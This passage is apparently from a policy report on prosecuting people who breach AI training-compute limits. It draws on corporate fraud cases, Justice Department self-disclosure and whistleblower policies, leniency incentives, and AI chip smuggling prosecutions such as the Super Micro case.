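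When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan edited his staff's summary to remove the fact that the hackers had taken data. The edit was strong evidence that he knew what he was hiding. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the Commission's investigation and concealing a felony.

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge gave Sullivan three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The judge warned that the next person in Sullivan's position should expect custody, and questioned why prosecutors hadn't charged Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive when Uber paid the hackers. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting Sullivan's argument that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access.

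### Who gets convicted

The American prosecutors in all three cases built their charges on the deception of a regulator. Deception is usually easier to prove than a crime of making a dangerous decision, because prosecutors can compare what someone told the agency with the company's records. To convict someone for MCAS itself, prosecutors would have needed a law against the design choice and proof that a particular person understood the danger. Forkner's acquittal shows the limits of deception charges. A false statement is not enough to convict if the jury thinks the speaker believed it, or if the charge also requires proof that someone lost money.

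A compute limit forbids the run itself, so prosecutors would not face the difficulty they had with MCAS. The legislature should still make lying in a compute declaration a separate crime that requires no proof of loss.

Most of the people convicted ranked below the top, partly because the way companies communicate can make a chief executive's knowledge harder to prove. Engineers write code and emails, and middle managers draft the answers to regulators, but a chief executive may receive the same information in a meeting or a thick folder. At HealthSouth, too, the finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but the jury acquitted the chief executive they blamed.

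Chief executives have gone to prison when they told the lies themselves. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, pitched its technology to investors in person and was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison for defrauding them. Founders of AI companies who deal directly with regulators and investors may leave more evidence against themselves than Volkswagen's Martin Winterkorn did.

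### Scapegoats or examples

The four managers convicted in Braunschweig called themselves *Bauernopfer*, pawns sacrificed to save more important pieces. The presiding judge partly agreed, saying that they were not solely responsible, that the fraud had depended on a division of labour in a very hierarchical company, and that prosecutors had never charged some people who had played key roles. He also said that his court would probably not have dropped some of the other cases.

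Companies have a reason to encourage this outcome, because blaming engineers protects the board and the share price. Volkswagen at first blamed a group of rogue engineers. The contrast is worse because Schmidt earned about $170,000 a year, less than a hundredth of what Winterkorn made in 2014. Stadler's suspended sentence also looks lenient beside Schmidt's seven years in prison, although different courts punished them for different conduct.

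Even if Liang was a scapegoat, he could still be guilty. He spent years helping to build and improve a device whose only purpose was to cheat, and he could have refused. If courts excused employees for following orders, a company could break the law safely by passing each order down to somebody junior. Cox hoped that Liang's punishment would deter other engineers and executives, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case*. An engineer who receives a similar order can now cite Liang's sentence as a reason to refuse it.

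It is hard to tell how many engineers would refuse an illegal order because others had gone to prison. The two American sentences total 124 months, or about three months for each of the 40 people whom prosecutors had identified by early 2018. If the two German prison terms survive appeal, the average rises to about five months. An engineer weighing a few expected months in prison against the near-certain loss of a career might still obey. Some people also refuse without any such example. Two weeks after Schmidt's first meeting with the Californian regulators, and before any court had punished anyone, another Volkswagen engineer abandoned the script and told them the truth.

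Convicting engineers can also make wrongdoing harder to investigate. About 40 Volkswagen employees began deleting documents when a company lawyer warned them that they would soon have to preserve everything. Witnesses who fear prosecution also have a reason to lie, and the Braunschweig judge said that some who testified before him had done so. Prosecutors there now have 34 cases of suspected false testimony. Convictions work best at teaching engineers to refuse to take part in violations if refusing, or confessing early, leaves them clearly better off than keeping quiet.

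### Whom to charge at an AI developer

In the previous section's split training run, the research head planned the breach and deceived the compliance officer, so prosecutors should charge the research head first. Like Liang, the run leader knowingly did the technical work on someone else's plan. Convicting the run leader would be fair, but they may be more useful as a witness. A light sentence in return for early and truthful evidence would still show other engineers that following orders is no excuse. The cluster engineer only reserved chips and should not face charges just because their name is in the logs.

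If the developer sends someone to mislead an inspector, that person is in Schmidt's position and will be the easiest to convict. Prosecutors should then ask who wrote the script, who approved it and who received reports afterwards, because if they prosecute only the person who was sent, those who gave the orders can send someone else. Schmidt emailed updates to his boss and ten other senior people during his trip.

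Rank alone is a poor reason to charge a chief executive with a crime that requires knowledge, and Winterkorn's case shows how long such a charge can go unresolved. Under the draft law's lesser offence, a prosecutor would have to prove only that a named officer took no reasonable steps to prevent the breach, not that the officer had read a written warning. A court could then reach a verdict without a decade of dispute over what was said in one meeting, though the sentence would be short.

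## How prosecutors get companies and insiders to identify the people responsible

Prosecutors usually need help from inside the company to find out who planned an illegal training run and who knew about it. American prosecutors get much of this help by offering cooperation credit, which is leniency for a company that hands over evidence against its own people.

The company normally hires an outside law firm to search its emails and interview its staff. These lawyers can learn things the FBI can't, because employees may refuse to talk to the FBI but can lose their jobs for refusing to answer their employer's questions. The lawyers warn employees that they represent only the company, which can pass on whatever the employees say.

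The best outcome for the company is a declination, in which prosecutors decide not to charge it. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charge, but the company must keep promises it makes in return. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge and drop it later if the company keeps its promises. A company that gets none of these may still receive a smaller fine for pleading guilty.

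Prosecutors who put too much pressure on a company can lose their cases against its people. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG avoided a trial over illegal tax shelters by signing a deferred prosecution agreement and paying $456 million. Prosecutors had pressed KPMG to stop paying the legal costs of staff who faced charges. A federal judge found that this violated the defendants' right to a lawyer and dismissed the case against 13 of them, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008. Prosecutors may no longer consider whether a company pays its employees' legal fees when deciding how much credit it gets for cooperating.

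### Justice Department policy since 2015

The current policy grew out of a memo by Sally Yates, then the Justice Department's second-ranking official. Yates (2015), in *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, acknowledged that senior executives "may be insulated from the day-to-day activity" in which misconduct occurs, and gave the department's lawyers six instructions:

1. Give a company no cooperation credit unless it identifies everyone involved, whatever their rank, and provides all the relevant facts about them.
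2. Investigate individuals from the beginning.
3. Keep criminal and civil lawyers in regular contact, so that someone who escapes a criminal charge may still face a civil one.
4. Don't let a settlement with the company protect its people, except in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved policy such as antitrust leniency.
5. Don't settle with the company without a plan for the individual cases, and record the reasons for not charging anyone.
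6. Consider suing individuals even if they couldn't pay much.

The all-or-nothing rule on credit was the biggest change. A company that gave prosecutors a million documents but shielded its chief executive would get no credit for the documents. Yates also told prosecutors to check the company's account against their own investigation, in case the company had played down someone's role.

The rule was hard to apply to large companies, where dozens of people may have played a minor part in a crime. In November 2018 Rod Rosenstein, who then held Yates's old post, relaxed it so that companies had to identify only people "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. He said prosecutors had not always enforced the stricter rule, because doing so would have delayed settlements and wasted resources. The Yates memo may therefore have changed practice less than its wording suggests.

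Lisa Monaco reversed the change in October 2021, arguing that it left companies too much freedom to decide whose role was substantial. In a compute breach, a developer might sincerely regard the cluster engineer's role in the split training run as insubstantial, even though that engineer could tell investigators who had asked for three different project names. In another memo in September 2022, Monaco told companies to hand over evidence about individuals promptly, and told prosecutors to try to finish the cases against individuals before, or at the same time as, they settled with the company. She also ordered every part of the department that prosecutes companies to write a policy on self-disclosure.

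The Department of Justice's Criminal Division went further in May 2025. Under its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, it "will decline to prosecute" a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Earlier versions had offered only a presumption that it would decline. The company must still identify everyone involved, attribute facts to particular sources rather than give a general narrative, give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims.

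In a December 2025 speech, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, called individual accountability the "strongest deterrent" and rated it well above a "massive fine" paid years after an investigation begins, according to *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (Jauregui, Ferrer and colleagues, 2025). He also said that prosecutors should pursue a company only when they can identify at least one culpable person whose conduct they can fairly attribute to it.

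That condition would greatly help a developer that was guilty only under the theory of collective knowledge. Prosecutors who followed Blanche's approach would have nobody to identify, so they would probably charge neither the developer nor its staff.

### The terms of the March 2026 policy

On 10 March 2026 the department extended the Criminal Division's approach, with some changes, to nearly all federal criminal cases against companies. The table gives the terms as Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* (2026) describes them. The last column shows an example in which the federal sentencing guidelines recommend a fine of at least $1 billion.

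| What the company did | Usual outcome | Fine in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported voluntarily, cooperated fully and repaired the damage, with no aggravating circumstances | Declination | None |
| Cooperated and repaired the damage, but its good-faith report did not qualify as voluntary, or there were aggravating circumstances (a "near miss") | Non-prosecution agreement, with 50–75% off the fine | $250–500 million |
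| Anything less | Prosecutors decide, with at most 50% off | $500 million or more |

A report counts as voluntary only if the company makes it reasonably promptly, before the department knows of the crime and before an investigation is imminent. Aggravating circumstances include serious harm, widespread misconduct and a criminal record, but prosecutors may decline to charge a company despite them. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that near misses previously earned a flat 75% reduction, so prosecutors now have more discretion over the fine. The new policy also replaced the National Security Division's own policy, which had covered export-control crimes.

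Davis Polk points out that a senior executive's involvement no longer counts as an aggravating circumstance. This could encourage a board to report a chief executive who ordered an illegal training run, because the company can still escape prosecution. But it also means that the policy deters such crimes only if prosecutors then convict the chief executive.

The one exception is antitrust, which has an older leniency programme. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) specifies that the exception covers only the Antitrust Division's enforcement of the antitrust statutes.

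The bargain worked as intended in a small case from July 2026. Campus Eye Management, a New Jersey optometry business, disclosed suspected healthcare fraud and kickbacks, cooperated and agreed to compensate victims. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the company and separately charged an executive, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Sets Priorities for New National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026).

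### How often individuals face charges

The best count of prosecutions of individuals predates all these changes. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, the law professor Brandon Garrett (2015) examined the 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in connection with only 104 of them (34%). The next table shows what happened to the 414 people charged.

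| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Pleaded guilty | 266 |
| Convicted at trial | 42 |
| Charges dismissed before trial | 52 |
| Acquitted at trial | 11 |
| Not convicted by the time of the study, because the case was pending or the accused was abroad or in hiding | 40 |

Only 128 of the 308 people convicted went to jail or prison, or about two for every five company agreements. Their sentences averaged 40 months. Most of the accused were middle managers of some kind. About 30% were chief executives (26), presidents (13), finance chiefs (28) or vice-presidents (59).

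If the 26 chief executives fared like the average defendant, about eight went to prison for 40 months each. That is roughly one for every 38 agreements, or an expected sentence of about one month per agreement. Many chief executives of settling companies had committed no crime, so the expected sentence for a guilty one was higher, but how much higher can't be estimated from Garrett's data.

Critics such as Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, blame the prosecutors. Rakoff argues that they settle with companies on lenient terms after hasty investigations, and that the compliance programmes they demand are often "little more than window-dressing". Another judge, Richard Leon, rejected a deferred prosecution agreement partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals, according to Garrett's article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2016, so judges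 have little power to insist on individual charges.

Garrett doubts that prosecuting more aggressively would solve the problem, because intent is hard to prove against people in complex organisations. Of the cases against individuals, 15% ended in dismissal or acquittal, far more than is typical of federal white-collar cases. Since prosecutors presumably charged the people they had the best evidence against, the cases they left out might have failed even more often. But Garrett notes that antitrust prosecutors charge individuals much more regularly, so priorities matter too. He would allow deferred prosecution only for companies that help identify the culprits, and would give prosecutors more time to bring complex cases.

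### Fewer prosecutions, and the department's answer

The policies introduced since 2015 have not stopped a long fall in white-collar prosecutions. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, obtains case-by-case records from the Justice Department. Its *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025) reports 10,909 prosecutions in the 1995 fiscal year, 10,162 in 2011 and 4,332 in 2024. *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (Wiggins and Palma, 2026) reports that there were fewer in 2025 than in any year since at least 1986. The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) counted 2,008 in the six months to March 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be a little over 4,000, half as many as 20 years earlier.

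These totals are a crude measure of how executives fare because they include identity theft, tax fraud and many other crimes unrelated to large companies. They also depend on where the government assigns its investigators. In 2025, FBI field offices told agents to spend about a third of their time on illegal immigration.

More specific figures are mixed. According to Mondaq, prosecutors announced nine foreign-bribery indictments involving individuals in 2023, when Monaco's rules were in force, and only four were related to a settlement with a company. But the Department of Justice reports that its Fraud Section charged 265 people in 2025, over 10% more than in 2024. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that more executives of big companies faced charges, because the people the section convicted at trial that year included medical professionals as well as corporate executives.

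The criticism grew sharper in July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal examined recent settlements. It found that the department had charged neither the company nor any individual in cases involving Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, even when prosecutors thought executives or managers were involved (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Alibaba and a payments affiliate had agreed to pay $600 million over illegal sales of drugs and pill presses on Alibaba's websites. CBS News' *Probe of Alibaba unearthed evidence it knowingly let dangerous drugs be sold* (2026) presents the settlement as part of a broader retreat from criminal cases over food, drug and medical device safety.

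*Corporate Convictions Have Plunged Under Trump* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Tysen Duva, the head of the Criminal Division, said in response that the department had decided each case on the evidence and the law. The Alibaba and EagleBank agreements also require the companies to keep cooperating, so charges against individuals could still follow. But Robert Luskin, a defence lawyer, said that companies were getting much more lenient treatment and that he saw no corresponding rise in individual prosecutions.

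Luskin's observation matters because the department justifies leniency towards companies as a way to reach the people responsible. If prosecutors decline to charge a company and then charge nobody else, the company and its executives have less to fear than from an ordinary fine. A developer that broke a compute limit might face tougher treatment. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that, under a memo of October 2026, prosecutors must give great weight to threats to national security when they consider charges for corporate fraud. The memo could cover a false declaration of training compute, if it amounted to fraud.

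### Why liability can make people hide violations

Threatening individuals may also reduce how much the company finds out. Suppose an engineer forgets to count the computation from a crashed run, and the total passes the limit by 3%. The engineer notices a week later and thinks that reporting the error carries a 10% chance of a year in prison, while keeping quiet carries a 3% chance of two years. The expected sentence is 0.1 years for reporting and 0.06 years for keeping quiet, so the engineer keeps quiet, and the regulator never learns about an error that other developers may be making too.

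Internal investigations have the same problem. An employee who knows that the company's lawyers will tell prosecutors everything they say may say less, hire their own lawyer or destroy evidence. About 40 Volkswagen employees destroyed evidence. It is hard to measure how common this is, because successful concealment leaves no record.

Aviation regulators waive some punishment for honest mistakes in return for information. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report confidentially to a system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or deliberate violations. A compute regulator could make a similar promise, with a short deadline and a check of the logs to confirm that the mistake was honest. The engineer's expected sentence for reporting would then fall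 to zero.

A promise limited to honest mistakes wouldn't help against a planned breach, because everyone who knows the truth may be guilty. In such cases, prosecutors need to offer something to people who have committed a crime.

### Antitrust leniency

Antitrust law offers the most generous deal. Since 1993, the first company in a cartel to confess before an investigation begins has been able to avoid prosecution. Its directors, officers and employees are also protected if they admit their part and cooperate, which is why Yates had to exempt the leniency programme from her rule against shielding individuals. Since 1994, individuals have been able to apply on their own if they confess before their company does. Ringleaders may not qualify, and since 2022 companies have also had to report promptly after discovering the crime.

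The programme works by making conspirators afraid of each other. Suppose a manager in a cartel faces four years in prison if convicted. If nobody confesses, there is a 30% chance that the authorities find the cartel anyway. If somebody else confesses first, the manager's conviction is certain. If r is the chance that somebody else confesses, the expected sentence for staying silent is

4 × [r + (1 − r) × 0.3] years.

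That is 1.2 years with r at zero and 2.6 years with r at 50%. Suppose the manager would lose friends and a career by confessing, and that this is as bad as two years in prison. The manager should then confess if r is above about 29%. Since the other members can make the same calculation, a rumour that somebody is talking to a lawyer may be enough to start a race to confess.

Reasonable evidence suggests that the programme works. Officials say that applications rose from about one a year under the previous, less certain policy to more than one a month. In 2009 the economist Nathan Miller studied the number of cartels that American authorities uncovered over 20 years. Discoveries rose just after the 1993 reform and then fell below their pre-reform level. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, but surviving cartels could also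 have become better at hiding, and prison sentences were getting longer at the time.

In a laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), participants played companies that could fix prices and report each other. Leniency for those who reported discouraged people from forming cartels but made the cartels that did form more stable. When the experimenters also paid people for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. Participants played for small sums and nobody risked prison, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

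The cartel leniency programme would have to change to work for compute limits. A cartel has several members, each of which can gain by betraying the others, but an illegal training run may involve only one developer. If leniency went only to companies, that developer would have no rival that might report first. The law would have to promise leniency to individuals as well, so that employees have a reason to report before the developer or their colleagues do.

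Under the March 2026 policy, a company can lose its declination if an insider reaches the department first, but a guilty insider has no equivalent guarantee. In April 2024 the Criminal Division began a pilot programme offering non-prosecution agreements to individuals who disclosed certain corporate crimes, but it excluded chief executives, finance chiefs and organisers of the crime. Excluding the organisers seems fair, but it also means prosecutors can't use the programme to gain the cooperation of the people with the most evidence.

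### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Employees who did nothing wrong don't need leniency, but they still take a risk by reporting. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

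Financial rewards seem to encourage insiders to report fraud. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

In early 2024 Monaco announced a Justice Department programme to reward whistleblowers, which Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse describes as a complement to the Securities and Exchange Commission's existing one. Under the pilot, which began that August, a whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million that the government confiscates and up to 5% of the next $400 million, for a maximum of $50 million. The government must confiscate more than $1 million, awards are discretionary, and anyone who played a meaningful part in the crime is ineligible. In May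 2025 the department extended the programme to more subjects, including sanctions and customs offences.

Whistleblowers can't count on such payments. Paul Weiss reports that awards at the Securities and Exchange Commission have slowed as it examines claims more closely.

The department also tries to keep whistleblower rewards from discouraging internal reports. If a whistleblower tells both the company and the department, the company can still receive a declination, even if the department heard first. To qualify, the company must report to the department as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report. The policy that federal prosecutors' local offices adopted in 2023 had no such exception and did not apply once a whistleblower had reported misconduct directly to the department, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Expands the Reach of Its Policies on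 Self-Disclosure of Corporate Misconduct*.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A compute limit would partly solve this problem, because exceeding it would be illegal.

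Several American measures would go further:

- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law related to AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away.
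- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025, would pay people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines.
- California's SB 53, already in force, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

Grassley's bill would protect more people than California's law, which might not cover an engineer who maintains training software and happens to notice something odd. But the bill offers no reward for reporting, and double back pay might not be enough to persuade an engineer whose unvested shares are worth several million dollars to come forward.

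### A developer that discovers its own breach

The split training run from the earlier section shows how these incentives would combine. The research head has disguised three stages of one model as three projects. Their combined compute passes the cap of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the thirteenth day of the last stage. On the twentieth day, with the total at about 5.5 × 10²⁵, a junior engineer opens the settings file and sees that the supposedly new model started from the previous project's saved parameters. Assume that the draft compute offence is in force, that the March 2026 policy applies to it, and that the minimum fine is $1 billion. The model is worth $3 billion, and the authorities will destroy it if they learn of the breach.

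If the company's board reports the breach, the company avoids the fine but loses the model, which costs it $3 billion. If the board stays silent and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding out, the expected cost is 0.3 × ($3 billion + the $1 billion fine), or $1.2 billion. Silence therefore has the lower expected cost, and no discount on the fine can change that, because reporting already reduces the fine to zero.

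If the engineer tells the company's lawyers, the board's calculation can change, because the engineer may also tell the government. Suppose this raises the chance of discovery to 80%. Silence now costs an expected $3.2 billion, slightly more than reporting. The 120-day exception also encourages the board to report. Without it, a board that learned the engineer had already gone to the department could expect only a near-miss discount. It would then pay at least $250 million on top of losing the model, and might prefer to risk staying silent.

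The government could make reporting much more attractive by letting the developer keep the last copy it saved before the total passed the cap, which it was legally allowed to build. If reporting then cost the developer only the most recent week of training, worth perhaps $300 million, the board should report even if the chance of discovery were only 30%.

A badly drafted compute law could undermine all this. A report isn't voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it to the Justice Department. If the law required developers to report every breach to the department, an honest developer could miss out on a declination because it obeyed the law. The legislature should either require developers to report to a separate AI regulator instead or specify that a prompt compulsory report earns full credit. If it chooses a separate regulator, developers should report to the department as well,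 because a report made only to another agency rarely qualifies.

Leniency for the company doesn't extend to the research head, who planned the breach. The company has to name the research head to get full credit, and it loses nothing by doing so. The research head's best chance of leniency is to reach prosecutors first with evidence they lack. In the earlier example, the only evidence against the chief executive was a budget labelled "phase 3 of 3", and prosecutors needed a witness who had discussed the label with the chief executive, as the research head may have done.

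Suppose the research head expects six years in prison if convicted, but three after an early confession. At a 30% chance of conviction, the expected sentence for staying silent is 1.8 years, so the research head keeps quiet. At 80%, it is 4.8 years, and confessing is better. By raising the chance of conviction, the engineer's report can therefore lead the research head to confess too. But prosecutors can only recommend a sentence, and judges sometimes impose a longer one, as happened to Liang. A law that set a maximum sentence for early, truthful confessions would make the offer easier to trust. The research head also has a motive to lie about the chief executive, so prosecutors should look for messages or other witnesses that support the story.

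The junior engineer had committed no crime before the twentieth day, because they didn't know that the three projects were one model. If they keep the run going now, they will be knowingly breaking the cap, which is the main offence in the draft and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. An immediate report removes that risk. The engineer should tell somebody outside the research head's chain of command, such as the board's lawyers, and keep a record of when they did. They should also tell the regulator, because the company may decide not to.

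A percentage reward could work badly here. The Justice Department's pilot doesn't cover violations of compute limits, and an unreleased model has generated no revenue to confiscate. If the new law instead paid 10% of the fine, the engineer would receive $100 million if the company paid the full $1 billion, but nothing if the company reported itself and paid no fine. The engineer would then have a reason to bypass the company, or to wait until it had missed its chance at a declination, while the illegal run continued. A fixed reward of, say, $5 million, payable whether or not the company is fined and reduced for every day of delay, would give the engineer a reason to report immediately to both the company and the government.

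## Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips and stealing AI trade secrets

The people who face prison over AI technology are mostly brokers who allegedly sent chips to China without a licence and engineers who copied their employers' secrets. Prosecutors don't accuse any of them of training or releasing a dangerous model. Nobody has gone to prison for exceeding a compute limit, because no such limit is in force yet. The chip-smuggling cases are the closest guide to how such a prosecution might go, because smugglers break a rule about computing power and then try to deceive the people who check compliance, as a developer with a secret training run would.

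### The Export Control Reform Act

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules apply to many of the graphics processing units (GPUs) sold by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for large training runs. They also apply to data-centre computers (servers) that contain restricted chips.

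The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a crime to wilfully break export controls. A person can get up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The Act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors can charge people whose shipment never left the country. The Commerce Department can still impose a civil fine on someone who didn't know the export was unlawful. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and money laundering, which carries up to 20. Money laundering charges can cover payments sent from abroad to fund the exports.

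The wilfulness requirement could protect a broker who honestly believed the chips would stay in Malaysia. But people who hide a destination tend to leave evidence that they knew they had to hide it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a case that prosecutors in Georgia brought in March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. Kelly had drafted a message to possible business partners that called China "a banned country for distribution". Zheng allegedly told Kelly to remove every reference to China, because the references would draw the government's attention to a breach of the embargo. When Kelly answered that other people had already heard the same thing, Zheng replied that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them.

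English had also signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. The order was for 750 servers at about $170 million, and 600 of them contained restricted chips. It fell through after the seller noticed that Zheng's company was Chinese and the chip maker could not verify the supposed buyer in Thailand. English allegedly tried again with another Thai company and 500 servers, but that attempt also failed. The companies' own checks stopped these exports two years before anyone was arrested.

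### Front companies in Florida, Texas and California

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips for China. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied chips through an electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jing Chen, with joining the conspiracy.

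The indictment alleges that the four sent 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand and received more than $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and one of 50 more powerful H200 chips. Ho faces four export counts, the same as the number of shipments, so the government seems to have charged the failed exports too. The maximum sentences for all of Ho's charges add up to 330 years. No judge would impose anything like that, but press releases about such cases usually lead with the maximum.

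The Houston investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, involved far more money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice the gross gain.

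The government charged two more businessmen in the same operation. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly had workers strip the Nvidia labels from chips and replace them with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Benlin Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. Prosecutors say Yuan found people to inspect the relabelled chips, agreed to have them not mention China, and later discussed what false story to tell the authorities who had seized a shipment. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to 10, because prosecutors charged Yuan under the Export Control Reform Act and Gong only with conspiring to smuggle.

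Agents arrested Greg Lui in Los Angeles on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) says Lui smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024 and names his company as Earthmade Computer. The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). Exports to those two countries did not need a licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the servers left the United States.

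Before the arrests in these cases, agents had arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025 over shipments that prosecutors said included H100s. Geng and Yang ran another Californian company, ALX Solutions.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that five federal prosecutions, with 14 defendants in total, have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it does not say which case the ruling came from. American judges usually exclude evidence because investigators obtained it unlawfully, for instance by searching a phone without a proper warrant. Such a ruling can be especially damaging when the crime requires wilfulness, because shipping records can prove that chips went to China, but without the defendant's messages there may be little to prove that the defendant knew it was illegal.

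### Super Micro

The largest case involves a much more senior defendant. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Liaw was then a senior executive and board member. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The indictment describes Sun as a broker and "fixer", according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

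Prosecutors say that the scheme began around October 2023 and involved servers worth about $2.5 billion, only part of which they have traced to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought the $2.5 billion in servers and sent on $510 million worth.

The group allegedly deceived inspectors about where the servers had gone. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that its inspectors saw non-working dummies because the real machines were already in China, and that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer. The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for that December. EconoTimes reports that a recording from the evening before the inspection shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then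 allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

Anyone designing inspections for a compute limit would have to plan for the same tricks. Inspectors can't distinguish a working server from an empty one by counting boxes and serial numbers. They could instead choose servers at random and have each perform a calculation that only a working chip of the declared model could finish in the time allowed.

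Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and obstructing justice. A plea agreement dated 12 November requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The court has set sentencing for September 2027, after Liaw's expected trial, which would let the judge take any testimony into account. Sun is under home detention in New York.

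Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison. In August, Gerut (2026) wrote in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the court had moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. In December, EconoTimes gave 3 May 2027 as Liaw's next court date, which may reflect another delay. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a new defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. It says some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, and its customers. Shao runs a Chinese electronics company and allegedly helped finance Megaspeed's purchases and coordinate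 shipments to China. International Business Times' *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed Puts U.S. Export Controls Under New* (2026) reports that a co-defendant introduced Shao at one meeting as Megaspeed's chief financial officer. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia, and officials say Nvidia has cooperated.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro either, although American law would probably let them if they can prove their case against Liaw, because selling $2.5 billion worth of servers would benefit the company that made them. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has called the company a victim. In June 2026 a grand jury subpoenaed the company for documents about Liaw and the other defendants, so the government was still investigating after the first indictment.

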